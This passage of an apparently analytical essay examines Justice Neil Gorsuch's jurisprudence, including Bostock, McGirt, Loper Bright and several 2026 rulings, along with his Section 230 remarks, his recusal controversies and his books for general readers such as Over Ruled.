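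Alito also attacked the test itself, arguing that the man and the woman in Gorsuch's example differ in orientation as well as sex, since he is gay and she is straight. If the comparison is between a gay man and a lesbian, the employer fires both. An employer could also reject everyone who ticks a box marked "homosexual" without learning any applicant's sex, and the employees' lawyer had conceded at argument that this would not be sex discrimination. Gorsuch answered that rejecting everyone who ticks a box marked "black or Catholic" would plainly be illegal, even if the employer never learned which one applied. But both of those traits are protected, as Alito pointed out, so the example assumes what Gorsuch needed to prove. A better analogy for Gorsuch's side is an employer who fires anyone married to a person of another race, which is race discrimination even though the rule treats all races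 alike.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh's separate dissent is harder to answer. He argued that textualists look for the ordinary meaning of a phrase, which can differ from the combined literal meanings of its words, and that ordinary speakers have always distinguished sex discrimination from discrimination against gay people. Gorsuch responded that people in conversation name the most informative cause of a firing, while every cause counts under the law. His response fits the definition of "because of" in earlier cases well, but it is less convincing as an account of how a reader in 1964 would have understood the whole sentence.

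### *McGirt* and the Creek reservation

*McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) also depended on what Congress had enacted rather than what people had assumed. An Oklahoma court had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, of sex crimes against a child. Under an 1885 federal law, a state can't try an Indian (the statute's term) for certain serious crimes committed on a reservation. McGirt's crimes took place on land the United States had promised to the Creek Nation by treaty in the 1830s, after forcing the Creeks out of Georgia and Alabama. Oklahoma argued the reservation no longer existed.

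Gorsuch, writing for himself and the four liberal justices, started from the rule that only Congress can break a treaty with a tribe or shrink its reservation, and asked whether any statute had done so. Around 1900 Congress had divided the Creek lands into private plots, many of which passed to white settlers, and had abolished the tribe's courts. But selling a plot of land does not change which government has authority over it, and none of the statutes contained language giving up the reservation. Oklahoma had prosecuted Indians there for more than a century. Gorsuch thought this showed only that the state had long acted without authority, and that treating the practice as law would reward the state for ignoring the treaty.

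Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, joined by Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh. He argued that the Court's precedents required judges to consider the whole context, and that Congress had dismantled the Creek government so thoroughly before Oklahoma became a state in 1907 that nobody at the time could have thought a reservation survived. He also warned that the decision put decades of convictions in doubt and unsettled authority over eastern Oklahoma, including most of Tulsa. The precedents did allow evidence from outside the statute, which supported Roberts's method. But in 2016 the Court had unanimously ruled that disputed land in Nebraska was still part of a reservation, although the tribe had been almost absent from it for over 120 years. Gorsuch answered the warning about consequences by saying that Congress could change the law whenever it wished.

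State courts soon applied *McGirt* to the reservations of other tribes, including the Cherokee. Then Justice Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, one of the five in the majority, and the Court ruled 5–4 for Oklahoma in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022). The defendant, a non-Indian, had neglected his Cherokee stepdaughter. Kavanaugh wrote that a reservation is part of the state around it, so the state can prosecute crimes by non-Indians against Indians there alongside the federal government unless federal law prevents it. Gorsuch objected that this reversed a presumption dating from 1832, under which states have no power over tribal lands unless Congress grants it. The reservations still exist, and Oklahoma still can't try Indians there for major crimes, but it can now try non-Indians, who make up most of the population, whether or not the victim is Indian.

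### *Loper Bright* and the end of Chevron deference

The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge by herring fishermen to a rule that made them pay for federal observers on their boats. The vote was 6–3 in one of the two combined cases and 6–2 in the other, which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson sat out. Roberts's majority opinion relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, as Gorsuch had in his 2016 concurrence. Gorsuch joined the opinion and wrote separately about precedent, since the obvious objection to overruling *Chevron* was that it had stood for forty years.

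His answer came from the common-law tradition, in which a court's judgment binds the parties but its opinion is only evidence of what the law is. Later judges should weigh that evidence by how well the opinion was reasoned, how it fits with other law and how it has worked in practice. Gorsuch found *Chevron* weak by these measures. The 1984 opinion had not discussed the Administrative Procedure Act. It departed from an older practice in which judges reached their own view of a statute, and courts had never agreed on how ambiguous a statute had to be before they deferred. The Supreme Court itself had not deferred under *Chevron* since 2016. Gorsuch also repeated his 2016 argument about reliance.

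Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson. She thought Congress would much rather have the Food and Drug Administration than a judge decide, for example, when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the drug laws. She also argued that precedents interpreting statutes deserve extra protection because Congress can correct them. Congress had left *Chevron* alone for four decades while writing statutes that assumed it, and courts had applied it in thousands of cases.

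That argument works for a person facing an agency that changes its rules, like the immigrant in *Gutierrez-Brizuela*, but not for Congress, which may have left gaps in statutes expecting agencies to fill them. Roberts tried to limit the disruption by saying that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* still stand. Oddly, this leaves some agency readings binding even though no court has found them to be the best ones. A more general worry about Gorsuch's theory of precedent is that if an opinion's weight depends on the quality of its reasoning, a judge who thinks a precedent is wrong will usually have grounds for giving it less weight.

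### Tariffs, talk therapy and guns in 2026

Gorsuch wrote seven opinions for the Court in the term that ended in 2026, according to the Supreme Court's *Opinions of the Court* list. He also wrote a concurrence in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency powers law that lets the president "regulate" imports, and the Court held 6–3 that the law does not authorize tariffs. Roberts's opinion applied the major questions doctrine, which requires executive officials to point to clear authority from Congress when they claim an extraordinary power. Gorsuch joined that opinion in full and used his concurrence to criticize nearly all of his colleagues.

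The three liberal justices agreed with the result but thought ordinary interpretation was enough to reach it. Gorsuch pointed out that some or all of them had earlier read broad statutes as allowing a vaccine mandate for 84 million people and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. He didn't see how they could now read the equally broad word "regulate" so narrowly. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito voted for the president even though, as Gorsuch remarked in a passage quoted in Reason's *Gorsuch Blasts Thomas, Alito, and Kavanaugh for Favoring Trump's Illegal Tariffs* (2026), they had "defended the major questions doctrine in the past." Gorsuch also rejected Thomas's argument that Congress may hand the president most of its powers, including the power over tariffs, without limit.

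Gorsuch cited English corporation law to show that the doctrine is not a recent invention. In a 1786 case, a company of knife makers had seized some badly made forks under one of its own bylaws. Parliament had given the company broad power to regulate its members, but the court declared the seizure unlawful because Parliament had not expressly granted the power to seize goods. Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading a statute in context, not as a special rule that protects Congress. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, concluded that Gorsuch is probably losing this debate and that a majority, potentially every other justice, agreed with Barrett.

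The concurrence is also in tension with *Bostock*. Gorsuch accepted that tariffs fall within the ordinary meaning of "regulate," but he wanted clearer statutory language. In *Bostock* he had refused to require clearer language, even though the result was important and unexpected. He can answer that a president who sets tariffs is using Congress's lawmaking power, while a worker suing an employer is only asking a court to apply a law. That difference is real, but it means that ordinary meaning is not enough for him when the executive claims broad power.

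In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to reverse the Tenth Circuit, Gorsuch's former court. Colorado barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor's identity exploration or gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, argued that the law violated her freedom of speech. The lower courts had treated it as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. Gorsuch disagreed, reasoning that Chiles only talked with her clients, that calling her speech a "treatment" didn't make it conduct, and that the law let her express one view but not the other. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter standard (Howe, 2026, *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban*).

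Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the decision could weaken states' power to regulate medical care, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). Law professor Jennifer Bard's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes a similar complaint about protecting children. Their concern is understandable because much of medicine consists of advice, and a state that licenses doctors presumably wants to stop bad advice before it hurts anyone. Gorsuch noted that malpractice suits remain available, but a patient must prove an injury to win one, while a licensing board can act before an injury occurs.

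In *United States v. Hemani*, decided on June 18, all nine justices ruled for a man whom prosecutors had charged with keeping a gun at home while using marijuana about every other day. Gorsuch wrote for seven. Since 2022 the Court has required modern gun laws to resemble historical ones, and the government compared its ban on gun possession by drug users to old laws against "habitual drunkards." The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026) described three differences Gorsuch found between those laws and the ban. The old laws covered people too drunk to manage their own affairs, they aimed mainly at idleness and vice instead of armed violence, and they generally provided some legal process before anyone lost his liberty. He wrote that under the government's theory, even a husband who regularly took his wife's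 sleeping pills would lose his right to a gun.

The ruling does not bar prosecuting addicts, people who are intoxicated at the time, or users whom the government can show to be dangerous. Jackson joined the opinion but doubted that judges can reliably do this kind of historical analysis. She would have weighed the government's reasons for a restriction against the burden it imposes. Her criticism applies more to the test than to this result, because the government lost on the comparison it had chosen.

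Gorsuch had written nothing for the Court in the next term by early November. The Supreme Court's list showed only two opinions, both unsigned.

### Is he a libertarian, and does he vote with Thomas and Alito?

People who call Gorsuch a libertarian usually have in mind his votes against prosecutors and executive agencies, such as those in *Hemani* and the tariff case. He also voted against prosecutors in *United States v. Davis* (2019), where he and the four liberals struck down a vague law that added years to sentences for gun crimes, and in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), where he wrote that states can't convict people of serious crimes without a unanimous jury. His record on executive power is unusually consistent. According to Notice & Comment, only he and Barrett had voted against the government in every recent major questions case, under presidents of both parties.

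Some of Gorsuch's other votes don't fit a libertarian reading of his record. In *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019) he wrote the 5–4 opinion allowing Missouri to execute a man who said that a rare disease would make lethal injection agonizing. In *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024) he wrote for six justices that cities may punish homeless people for camping on public land, even when they have no other place to sleep. He also joined *Dobbs* (2022), which overruled *Roe v. Wade* and let states ban abortion. A libertarian judge would presumably ask in each case how much the state was interfering with a person's life, but Gorsuch asks whether a legal text forbids the interference.

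Gorsuch disagreed with both Thomas and Alito in *Rehaif*, *Bostock*, *McGirt*, *Castro-Huerta* and the tariff case. But those cases became well known partly because of how the justices divided, so they make him look more independent than he is. He voted with both in *Dobbs*, *Loper Bright*, *Grants Pass* and *Chiles*, and in the decisions that expanded gun rights in 2022, ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023 and gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution in 2024. The three also voted together in the major questions cases until the president was Trump. He sides with them fairly reliably on abortion, guns and race, but much less so on tribal law, criminal procedure and, since 2026, presidential power.

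### Section 230 and artificial intelligence

Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects online services from liability for content that others provide. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of an American student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that YouTube lost this protection when it recommended Islamic State videos. An appeals court had ruled that recommendations are protected if the algorithm is a "neutral tool" that treats all subjects alike.

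Gorsuch raised AI at the argument on February 21, 2023, according to the official transcript republished by Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*. He took one of the statute's definitions to protect software that does things like "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content." A separate definition covers anyone who helps create content, which is not protected. He said that "artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today," and that this content would go beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting and so would not be protected, adding, "Let's assume that's right."

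Gorsuch assumed this only to ask the family's lawyer, Eric Schnapper, what followed for YouTube's recommendations. He offered three possibilities. The Court could say that YouTube creates its own content when it recommends a video, that recommending is just picking and choosing, or that the "neutral tools" test was mistaken because even a neutral algorithm can generate content. Under the third option, the Court would send the case back. Schnapper admitted that this was "not our theory," but he was happy to accept it. In May 2023 the Court disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230, because the family's underlying claim appeared to fail anyway.

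In July 2024, Gorsuch was the only justice to join Thomas's dissent when the Court declined to hear *Doe v. Snap*, another Section 230 case. A teacher had used Snapchat to groom a student, who then sued the company over the app's design. The lower courts held that Section 230 barred the suit. In the dissent, which was not about generative AI, Thomas argued that courts had stretched the law to protect companies from responsibility for their own conduct. He also argued that platforms call their algorithms their own speech when they want constitutional protection but disclaim responsibility for them when someone sues.

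By early December 2026 the Supreme Court had not decided whether Section 230 covers text written by an AI system. *Walters v. OpenAI*, an early suit over accusations a chatbot made up, didn't settle the question either, because a Georgia judge ruled for the company in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds.

### The Colorado property and the Anschutz recusal

In April 2023 Politico reported on the 2017 sale of a 40-acre property on the Colorado River that Gorsuch owned with two partners through a company. The property had been on the market for about two years. Nine days after the Senate confirmed Gorsuch, Brian Duffy, the chief executive of the law firm Greenberg Traurig, agreed to buy it for about $1.8 million. Gorsuch reported between $250,001 and $500,000 from the sale on his disclosure form but left the buyer's name blank.

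Politico counted at least 22 cases involving the firm that came before the Court after the sale. Gorsuch's vote was public in 12 of them, and he sided with the firm's clients in eight. Critics, including Senator Richard Durbin, said the sale showed why the Court needed binding ethics rules. Duffy said he had never spoken to Gorsuch and hadn't known Gorsuch was a part-owner when he first made an offer. Defenders said Gorsuch had disclosed the income. Eight votes out of 12 is far too few to suggest favoritism, but the omission matters because nobody reading the form could have checked for a conflict without the buyer's name.

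The two partners worked for Philip Anschutz, the former client who had recommended Gorsuch for the Tenth Circuit. In 2024 the Court took up a case about how much environmental review an 88-mile railway for carrying crude oil in Utah needed. Anschutz's oil and gas company, which was not a party, filed a brief asking for narrower reviews. Representative Hank Johnson and other House Democrats urged Gorsuch to step aside. On December 4, six days before the argument, the Court's clerk announced that Gorsuch would no longer take part, citing the ethics code the justices adopted in 2023.

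Critics complained that Gorsuch recused himself too late, since he had already been involved in the case and had avoided Anschutz's cases as an appeals judge. There is also an argument that he shouldn't have recused himself at all. Anyone can file a brief, and if a brief from an old client is enough to remove a justice, people could use one to choose who hears a case. This argument would be stronger if Anschutz had been only a client. All eight other justices ruled for the railway in May 2025, so Gorsuch's absence didn't change the result.

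## Books for general readers

Gorsuch, eleven other judges and the legal lexicographer Bryan Garner wrote *The Law of Judicial Precedent* (2016), a treatise for lawyers on when courts must follow earlier decisions. Gorsuch's three books since he joined the Supreme Court are for people without legal training.

### *A Republic, If You Can Keep It*

Gorsuch's 2019 book, *A Republic, If You Can Keep It*, takes its title from Benjamin Franklin's supposed answer when asked what kind of government the Constitutional Convention had produced. According to Law & Liberty's *Three Cheers (Very Nearly) for Justice Neil M. Gorsuch*, he put the book together with two former clerks, mostly from speeches, law review excerpts and his own judicial opinions.

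Gorsuch thinks separated powers protect people better than a list of rights does. He has pointed out that North Korea's constitution promises its citizens plenty of rights, but that these are worthless because nobody can check the ruler. Under the US Constitution, judges have life tenure so that they can rule for unpopular people, and a bill has to pass two chambers, so a majority usually has to bargain with a minority. The drawback is that a minority can also block laws that most people want, as southern senators did with civil rights bills for decades.

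He makes a similar case for originalism, arguing that if judges can update the Constitution, a right lasts only as long as they approve of it. He answers the charge that originalism ties the country to old prejudices by saying that the text's fixed meaning can apply to new cases. The ban on cruel punishments, for example, covers torture by laser, though lasers didn't exist in 1791. He also says the people can amend the text when it is unjust. He blames some of the Court's worst decisions on judges who ignored the original meaning, and cites *Dred Scott* (1857), which held that Black Americans could not be citizens.

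*Dred Scott* is an awkward example because Chief Justice Roger Taney insisted that he was applying the Constitution as its framers had understood it. An originalist has to reply that Taney got the history wrong, as many historians believe, but that would mean originalism didn't prevent his error. Sex discrimination is even harder for an originalist to address because few people in 1868 thought the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection would forbid it. Gorsuch could say, as he did about Title VII in *Bostock*, that a law's words can apply more broadly than its drafters expected. But relying more on that argument would leave judges less constrained by history.

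Gorsuch also reprinted criminal cases he had decided for defendants, to show that his methods don't always favor conservatives. In *Reviewing Justice Gorsuch's New Book* (Dorf on Law, 2019), the law professor Eric Segall called the book an originalist fantasy. He accepted that Gorsuch cares about the rule of law when the state takes away someone's liberty, but described this as one of Gorsuch's "priors." If Segall is right, those cases are evidence of what Gorsuch values but don't show that originalism led him to rule for the defendants.

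### *Over Ruled* and its figures

*Over Ruled: The Human Toll of Too Much Law*, written with Janie Nitze, came out in August 2024, a few weeks after the Court ended Chevron deference. Harvard Law School's *Drowning in red tape* traces the idea to a Tenth Circuit case about a home health care company. Medicare officials had accused the company of breaking rules in 2008, but they didn't adopt those rules until years later. In an interview reported in ABC News' *Americans are 'getting whacked' by too many laws and regulations*, Gorsuch said, "Too little law and we're not safe," but he thinks too much law endangers liberty.

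Gorsuch and Nitze wrote in *America Has Too Many Laws*, a magazine excerpt from the book, that less than a century ago all federal statutes fit in a single volume. By 2018 they filled 54 volumes and about 60,000 pages. Congress now passes an average of 344 laws a session, adding two to three million words, and the average bill has grown from about two pages in the 1950s to 18. Agency regulations filled more than 188,000 pages by 2021.

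Some of the comparisons are loose. Congress passed more than twice as many laws in a typical two-year session of the 1950s as it does now, so the growth is in the length of laws. The excerpt also gives the 1936 length of the Federal Register, the government's daily bulletin of agency actions, as 16 pages, and contrasts it with the more than 70,000 pages now added each year. The first issue had 16 pages, but the total for 1936 was about 2,600. The annual total has still grown more than twentyfold, but it includes proposals and notices as well as final rules. Gorsuch overlooked this in the National Constitution Center's *A Conversation With Justice Neil Gorsuch* (2024), where he described the whole annual total as new regulations.

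Nobody knows exactly how many federal crimes there are. The Justice Department tried to count them in the early 1980s and came up with about 3,000. According to Libertarian Guide's *Neil Gorsuch Says There Are Too Many Laws*, Gorsuch and Nitze cite scholars who now put statutory crimes above 5,000, and estimates that at least 300,000 regulations carry criminal penalties. Crimes are scattered throughout the statutes, and one section can define several, so researchers search for penalty language and estimate how many offenses each section creates. The 300,000 figure is much less reliable. It has circulated since at least 1991, when the law professor John Coffee cited it as one estimate, so it doesn't measure growth since then.

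Outside the Beltway's *Too Many Laws?* agreed that there are probably too many laws but found the page counts useless as evidence. Most rules apply to a narrow industry. The rule on the diameter of macaroni, for example, affects only pasta manufacturers. This is a good answer to Gorsuch's remark at the National Constitution Center that everyone in the audience had probably committed a federal felony that day. Most federal defendants face drug, immigration, gun or fraud charges. But a rarely used law can still matter if prosecutors can threaten people with it, and for this point Gorsuch and Nitze rely on individual cases.

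### The fisherman and the programmer

In Gorsuch's telling, John Yates was fishing in the Gulf of Mexico in 2007 when an officer came aboard and found 72 red grouper shorter than the 20-inch federal minimum. Yates thought the officer was measuring them wrong. The officer told him to set the fish aside, measured again at the dock a few days later, found only 69 short ones and became suspicious. Almost three years later, armed agents came to Yates's house. Prosecutors charged him under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal. The act allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying a "record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation.

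By the time of the trial, the minimum length for grouper was 18 inches. Yates spent 30 days in jail, including Christmas, and lost his boat and his living. In 2015 the Supreme Court threw out the Sarbanes-Oxley conviction 5–4. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of *Yates v. United States*, the Court held that a "tangible object" is one used to record or preserve information, so the term does not cover fish.

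In the book, Gorsuch left out the most incriminating evidence. According to the Court's opinion, reproduced in MyAttorneyUSA's *Yates v. US* (2024), the fish at the dock were slightly longer than the ones the officer had measured at sea. A crew member admitted that he had thrown the original fish overboard on Yates's orders and that he and Yates had replaced them with others. Gorsuch wrote only that the agent grew suspicious "from that and other evidence," as quoted in National Fisherman's *Justice's fish story misses the boat*. The jury also convicted Yates of destroying property to keep federal agents from seizing it, and he never challenged that conviction (Feldman, 2024).

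Ankush Khardori, a former federal prosecutor, attacked these omissions in Politico. Nitze replied that Politico had left out the same two facts in 2014 and that they "have nothing to do with why his story matters." Collins, in *An open invitation to Justice Neil Gorsuch and Janie Nitze*, quoted her reply and pointed out that Yates himself had written the 2014 article, which makes it a low standard for a Supreme Court justice's book. The Federalist's *Leftists Accuse Gorsuch Of Caring Too Much About Normal People* (2024) defended Gorsuch and Nitze, saying that they had mentioned the second conviction in a footnote and that the crew member's testimony was contradictory.

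Nitze is right that neither fact makes a fish a financial record. But Gorsuch asked at the National Constitution Center why the country has laws that make someone like Yates "a federal felon," and the second offense is also a felony, so Yates was still a felon after he won. The case does show that prosecutors used a charge with a 20-year maximum when they already had one that fit, with a maximum of five years. Even Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented because she thought a fish was plainly a tangible object, called the Sarbanes-Oxley provision "a bad law."

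Feldman, a law professor, thought Gorsuch had helped cause the problem he was describing. Feldman argued that prosecutors stretch statutes like this one because textualist judges look at the words and ignore the purpose, and he guessed that Gorsuch would have voted to uphold the conviction. He goes too far when he says textualists ignore context, since they often read a general phrase in light of the specific words around it, and "tangible object" follows "record" and "document." Gorsuch himself said both sides had good legal arguments. Still, a judge who considers purpose has an extra way to reject such charges. *Statutory Interpretation*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, suggested instead reading the law narrowly because it gave people too little notice of what it banned. Gorsuch has used that principle himself, in *Davis*, but it suits Yates poorly, since even if he had never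 heard of Sarbanes-Oxley, he can hardly have thought he was allowed to throw away fish that an officer had told him to keep.

The case of Aaron Swartz fits the argument better. Swartz, a programmer who wanted information to be free, used MIT's network to download millions of academic articles from the online library JSTOR. He returned them, and JSTOR said it preferred that nobody press charges. As Nitze told it, federal prosecutors offered him a few months in prison if he pleaded guilty to felonies. When he refused, they added charges that raised the maximum sentence to about 50 years. He died by suicide shortly before his trial, at 26. A judge would almost certainly have imposed far less, but a defendant deciding on a plea can't be sure of that. About 97 percent of federal felony cases end in guilty pleas, so juries rarely see how prosecutors use these laws.

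### Why law grew, and what to do about it

Gorsuch dates the change to about 1970 and describes two shifts in power, from the states to Washington and from Congress to federal agencies. An agency can write a rule, accuse someone of breaking it and have its own employee judge the case. One of the book's lighter examples is Marty, a Missouri magician who needed a federal license for his rabbit because a law on circuses and zoos also covered other "animal exhibitors." After Hurricane Katrina, the Agriculture Department also required a disaster plan for the rabbit. The plan was 28 pages long, which the expert Marty hired considered rather short. A later administration dropped the requirement.

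Gorsuch thinks a loss of trust underlies both shifts. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who toured the United States in the 1830s, admired how Americans formed associations to build schools and hospitals without waiting for the government. Gorsuch and Nitze argue that people who no longer trust their neighbors or local officials turn to law instead. They cite surveys showing that trust fell over roughly the same period in which law grew, but this is only a correlation, and there are more direct explanations. Around 1970, for example, Congress passed major laws on air pollution and workplace safety because voters were worried about smog and industrial accidents.

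The argument for moving power back to the states is weaker than the one about agencies. Gorsuch's main historical example is Carrie Buck, whom Virginia sterilized after the Supreme Court upheld its eugenics law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). He treats the case as a warning about deciding questions nationally, because the ruling revived a movement that had been losing in many states. But the ruling let Virginia enforce a law its own legislature had passed, and didn't require any state to sterilize anyone. Several of the book's most sympathetic victims were also fighting state laws. Texas police arrested Isis Brantley for braiding hair without a license, and Louisiana tried to stop the monks of Saint Joseph Abbey from selling simple caskets (Mingardi, *Freedom and the Lawmakers*).

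Most of the remedies are for legislatures to adopt. Gorsuch likes laws that let people use a professional license in another state, Texas's rule that agencies expire unless lawmakers renew them, and commissions in New York and New Jersey that look for old laws to repeal. He also mentions Idaho, which abolished its administrative code except for rules the governor considered necessary. That seems an odd example for someone who objects to executives making law. His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes until Congress abolished it. Stephen Breyer, later a justice, worked on that effort as a Senate aide in the 1970s. After the change, more people could afford to fly, and separate federal safety rules stayed in place.

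Some libertarians wanted the courts to do more. Reason (2025) pointed to the book's account of a Texas case brought by eyebrow threaders, who remove hair with a loop of cotton thread. The state required them to take 750 hours of cosmetology classes, none of which covered threading, until they sued and got the requirement struck down. The Dispatch's *Too Many Laws—and Too Little Judging* similarly complained that Gorsuch's focus on process obscured a serious threat to liberty. Because Gorsuch wants a basis in legal text before he strikes down a law, people like the threaders would often have to depend on legislatures that listen to the licensed trades.

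Other critics thought Gorsuch ignored the harms that regulation prevents. Ruth Marcus of *The Washington Post*, whom Collins also quoted, wrote of regulation that the book "undervalues its importance and benefits," though the missing facts bothered her more. CNN also found omissions in other stories, according to Khardori. Koppelman (2025), in *The Mystery of Neil Gorsuch*, agreed that law has become too complex even for lawyers but thought the book's "minimal-state fantasies" would hurt the people Gorsuch wants to help. In the magician's story, for example, licensing a rabbit is silly, but the rule came from a law meant to stop exhibitors from mistreating animals, and a reader can't judge that law without knowing how often it worked. Gorsuch and Nitze show that excessive regulation can ruin people, but not how common this is or which rules the country could safely do without.

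### *Heroes of 1776* and the 2026 interviews

*Heroes of 1776: The Story of the Declaration of Independence*, also written with Nitze, is a children's book about the men, women and children who took part in the break with Britain. It came out on May 5, 2026, two months before the Declaration's 250th anniversary. Gorsuch told *Reason* that the Declaration contained three great ideas: people are equal, their rights come from God and not from government, and they may rule themselves. He called the United States a "creedal nation" because it rests on those ideas and not on a religion, a common culture or a heritage.

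Some conservatives disagree, including JD Vance, who said at the 2024 Republican convention that America is not just an idea but a people with a shared history. Early American law didn't follow the creed either, since the Constitution protected slavery and a 1790 statute allowed only free white immigrants to become citizens. Gorsuch's view describes the country's promises better than its early laws, and in 2024 he called those promises a "national report card" with work still to do.

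In the same 2026 interview, Reason asked Gorsuch about originalism and whether America has too many laws. He discussed originalism together with equal justice under law, and returned to the growing complexity of state and federal regulation.

His book tour included ABC and CBS but leaned toward conservative and libertarian outlets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gorsuch Pitches Kids Book to Right, Insisting Court Nonpartisan* (2026). He repeatedly said that the justices agree unanimously in about 40 percent of their cases. The law professor Rick Hasen answered that agreement on bankruptcy statutes doesn't offset partisan splits in the cases that matter most. The tour began days after one such split, in which the Court further limited the Voting Rights Act over the dissents of all three liberal justices.

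### Book income and recusals

Gorsuch had made $1.4 million from his earlier books by then, according to disclosures cited by Bloomberg Government. An associate justice earns $306,600 a year and can add up to about $30,000 from teaching, but book income has no limit.

Penguin Random House published *A Republic*, and HarperCollins published the two later books. In 2020 Gorsuch did not recuse himself when the Court declined to hear *Nicassio v. Viacom*, a copyright case in which Penguin Random House was a party. In May 2025 he did recuse himself from *Baker v. Coates*, in which a writer accused the author Ta-Nehisi Coates of copying his work and also sued Penguin Random House's parent company. Four other justices recused themselves, including three who had book deals with Penguin Random House. The remaining four justices were two short of a quorum, so the lower court's ruling against the writer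 stood.

The order gave no reasons, but recusal was the better choice. A justice who receives royalties from a company has a continuing financial tie to it, unlike one who represented a client decades earlier. The writer probably lost little, because the Court refuses nearly all petitions of this kind.
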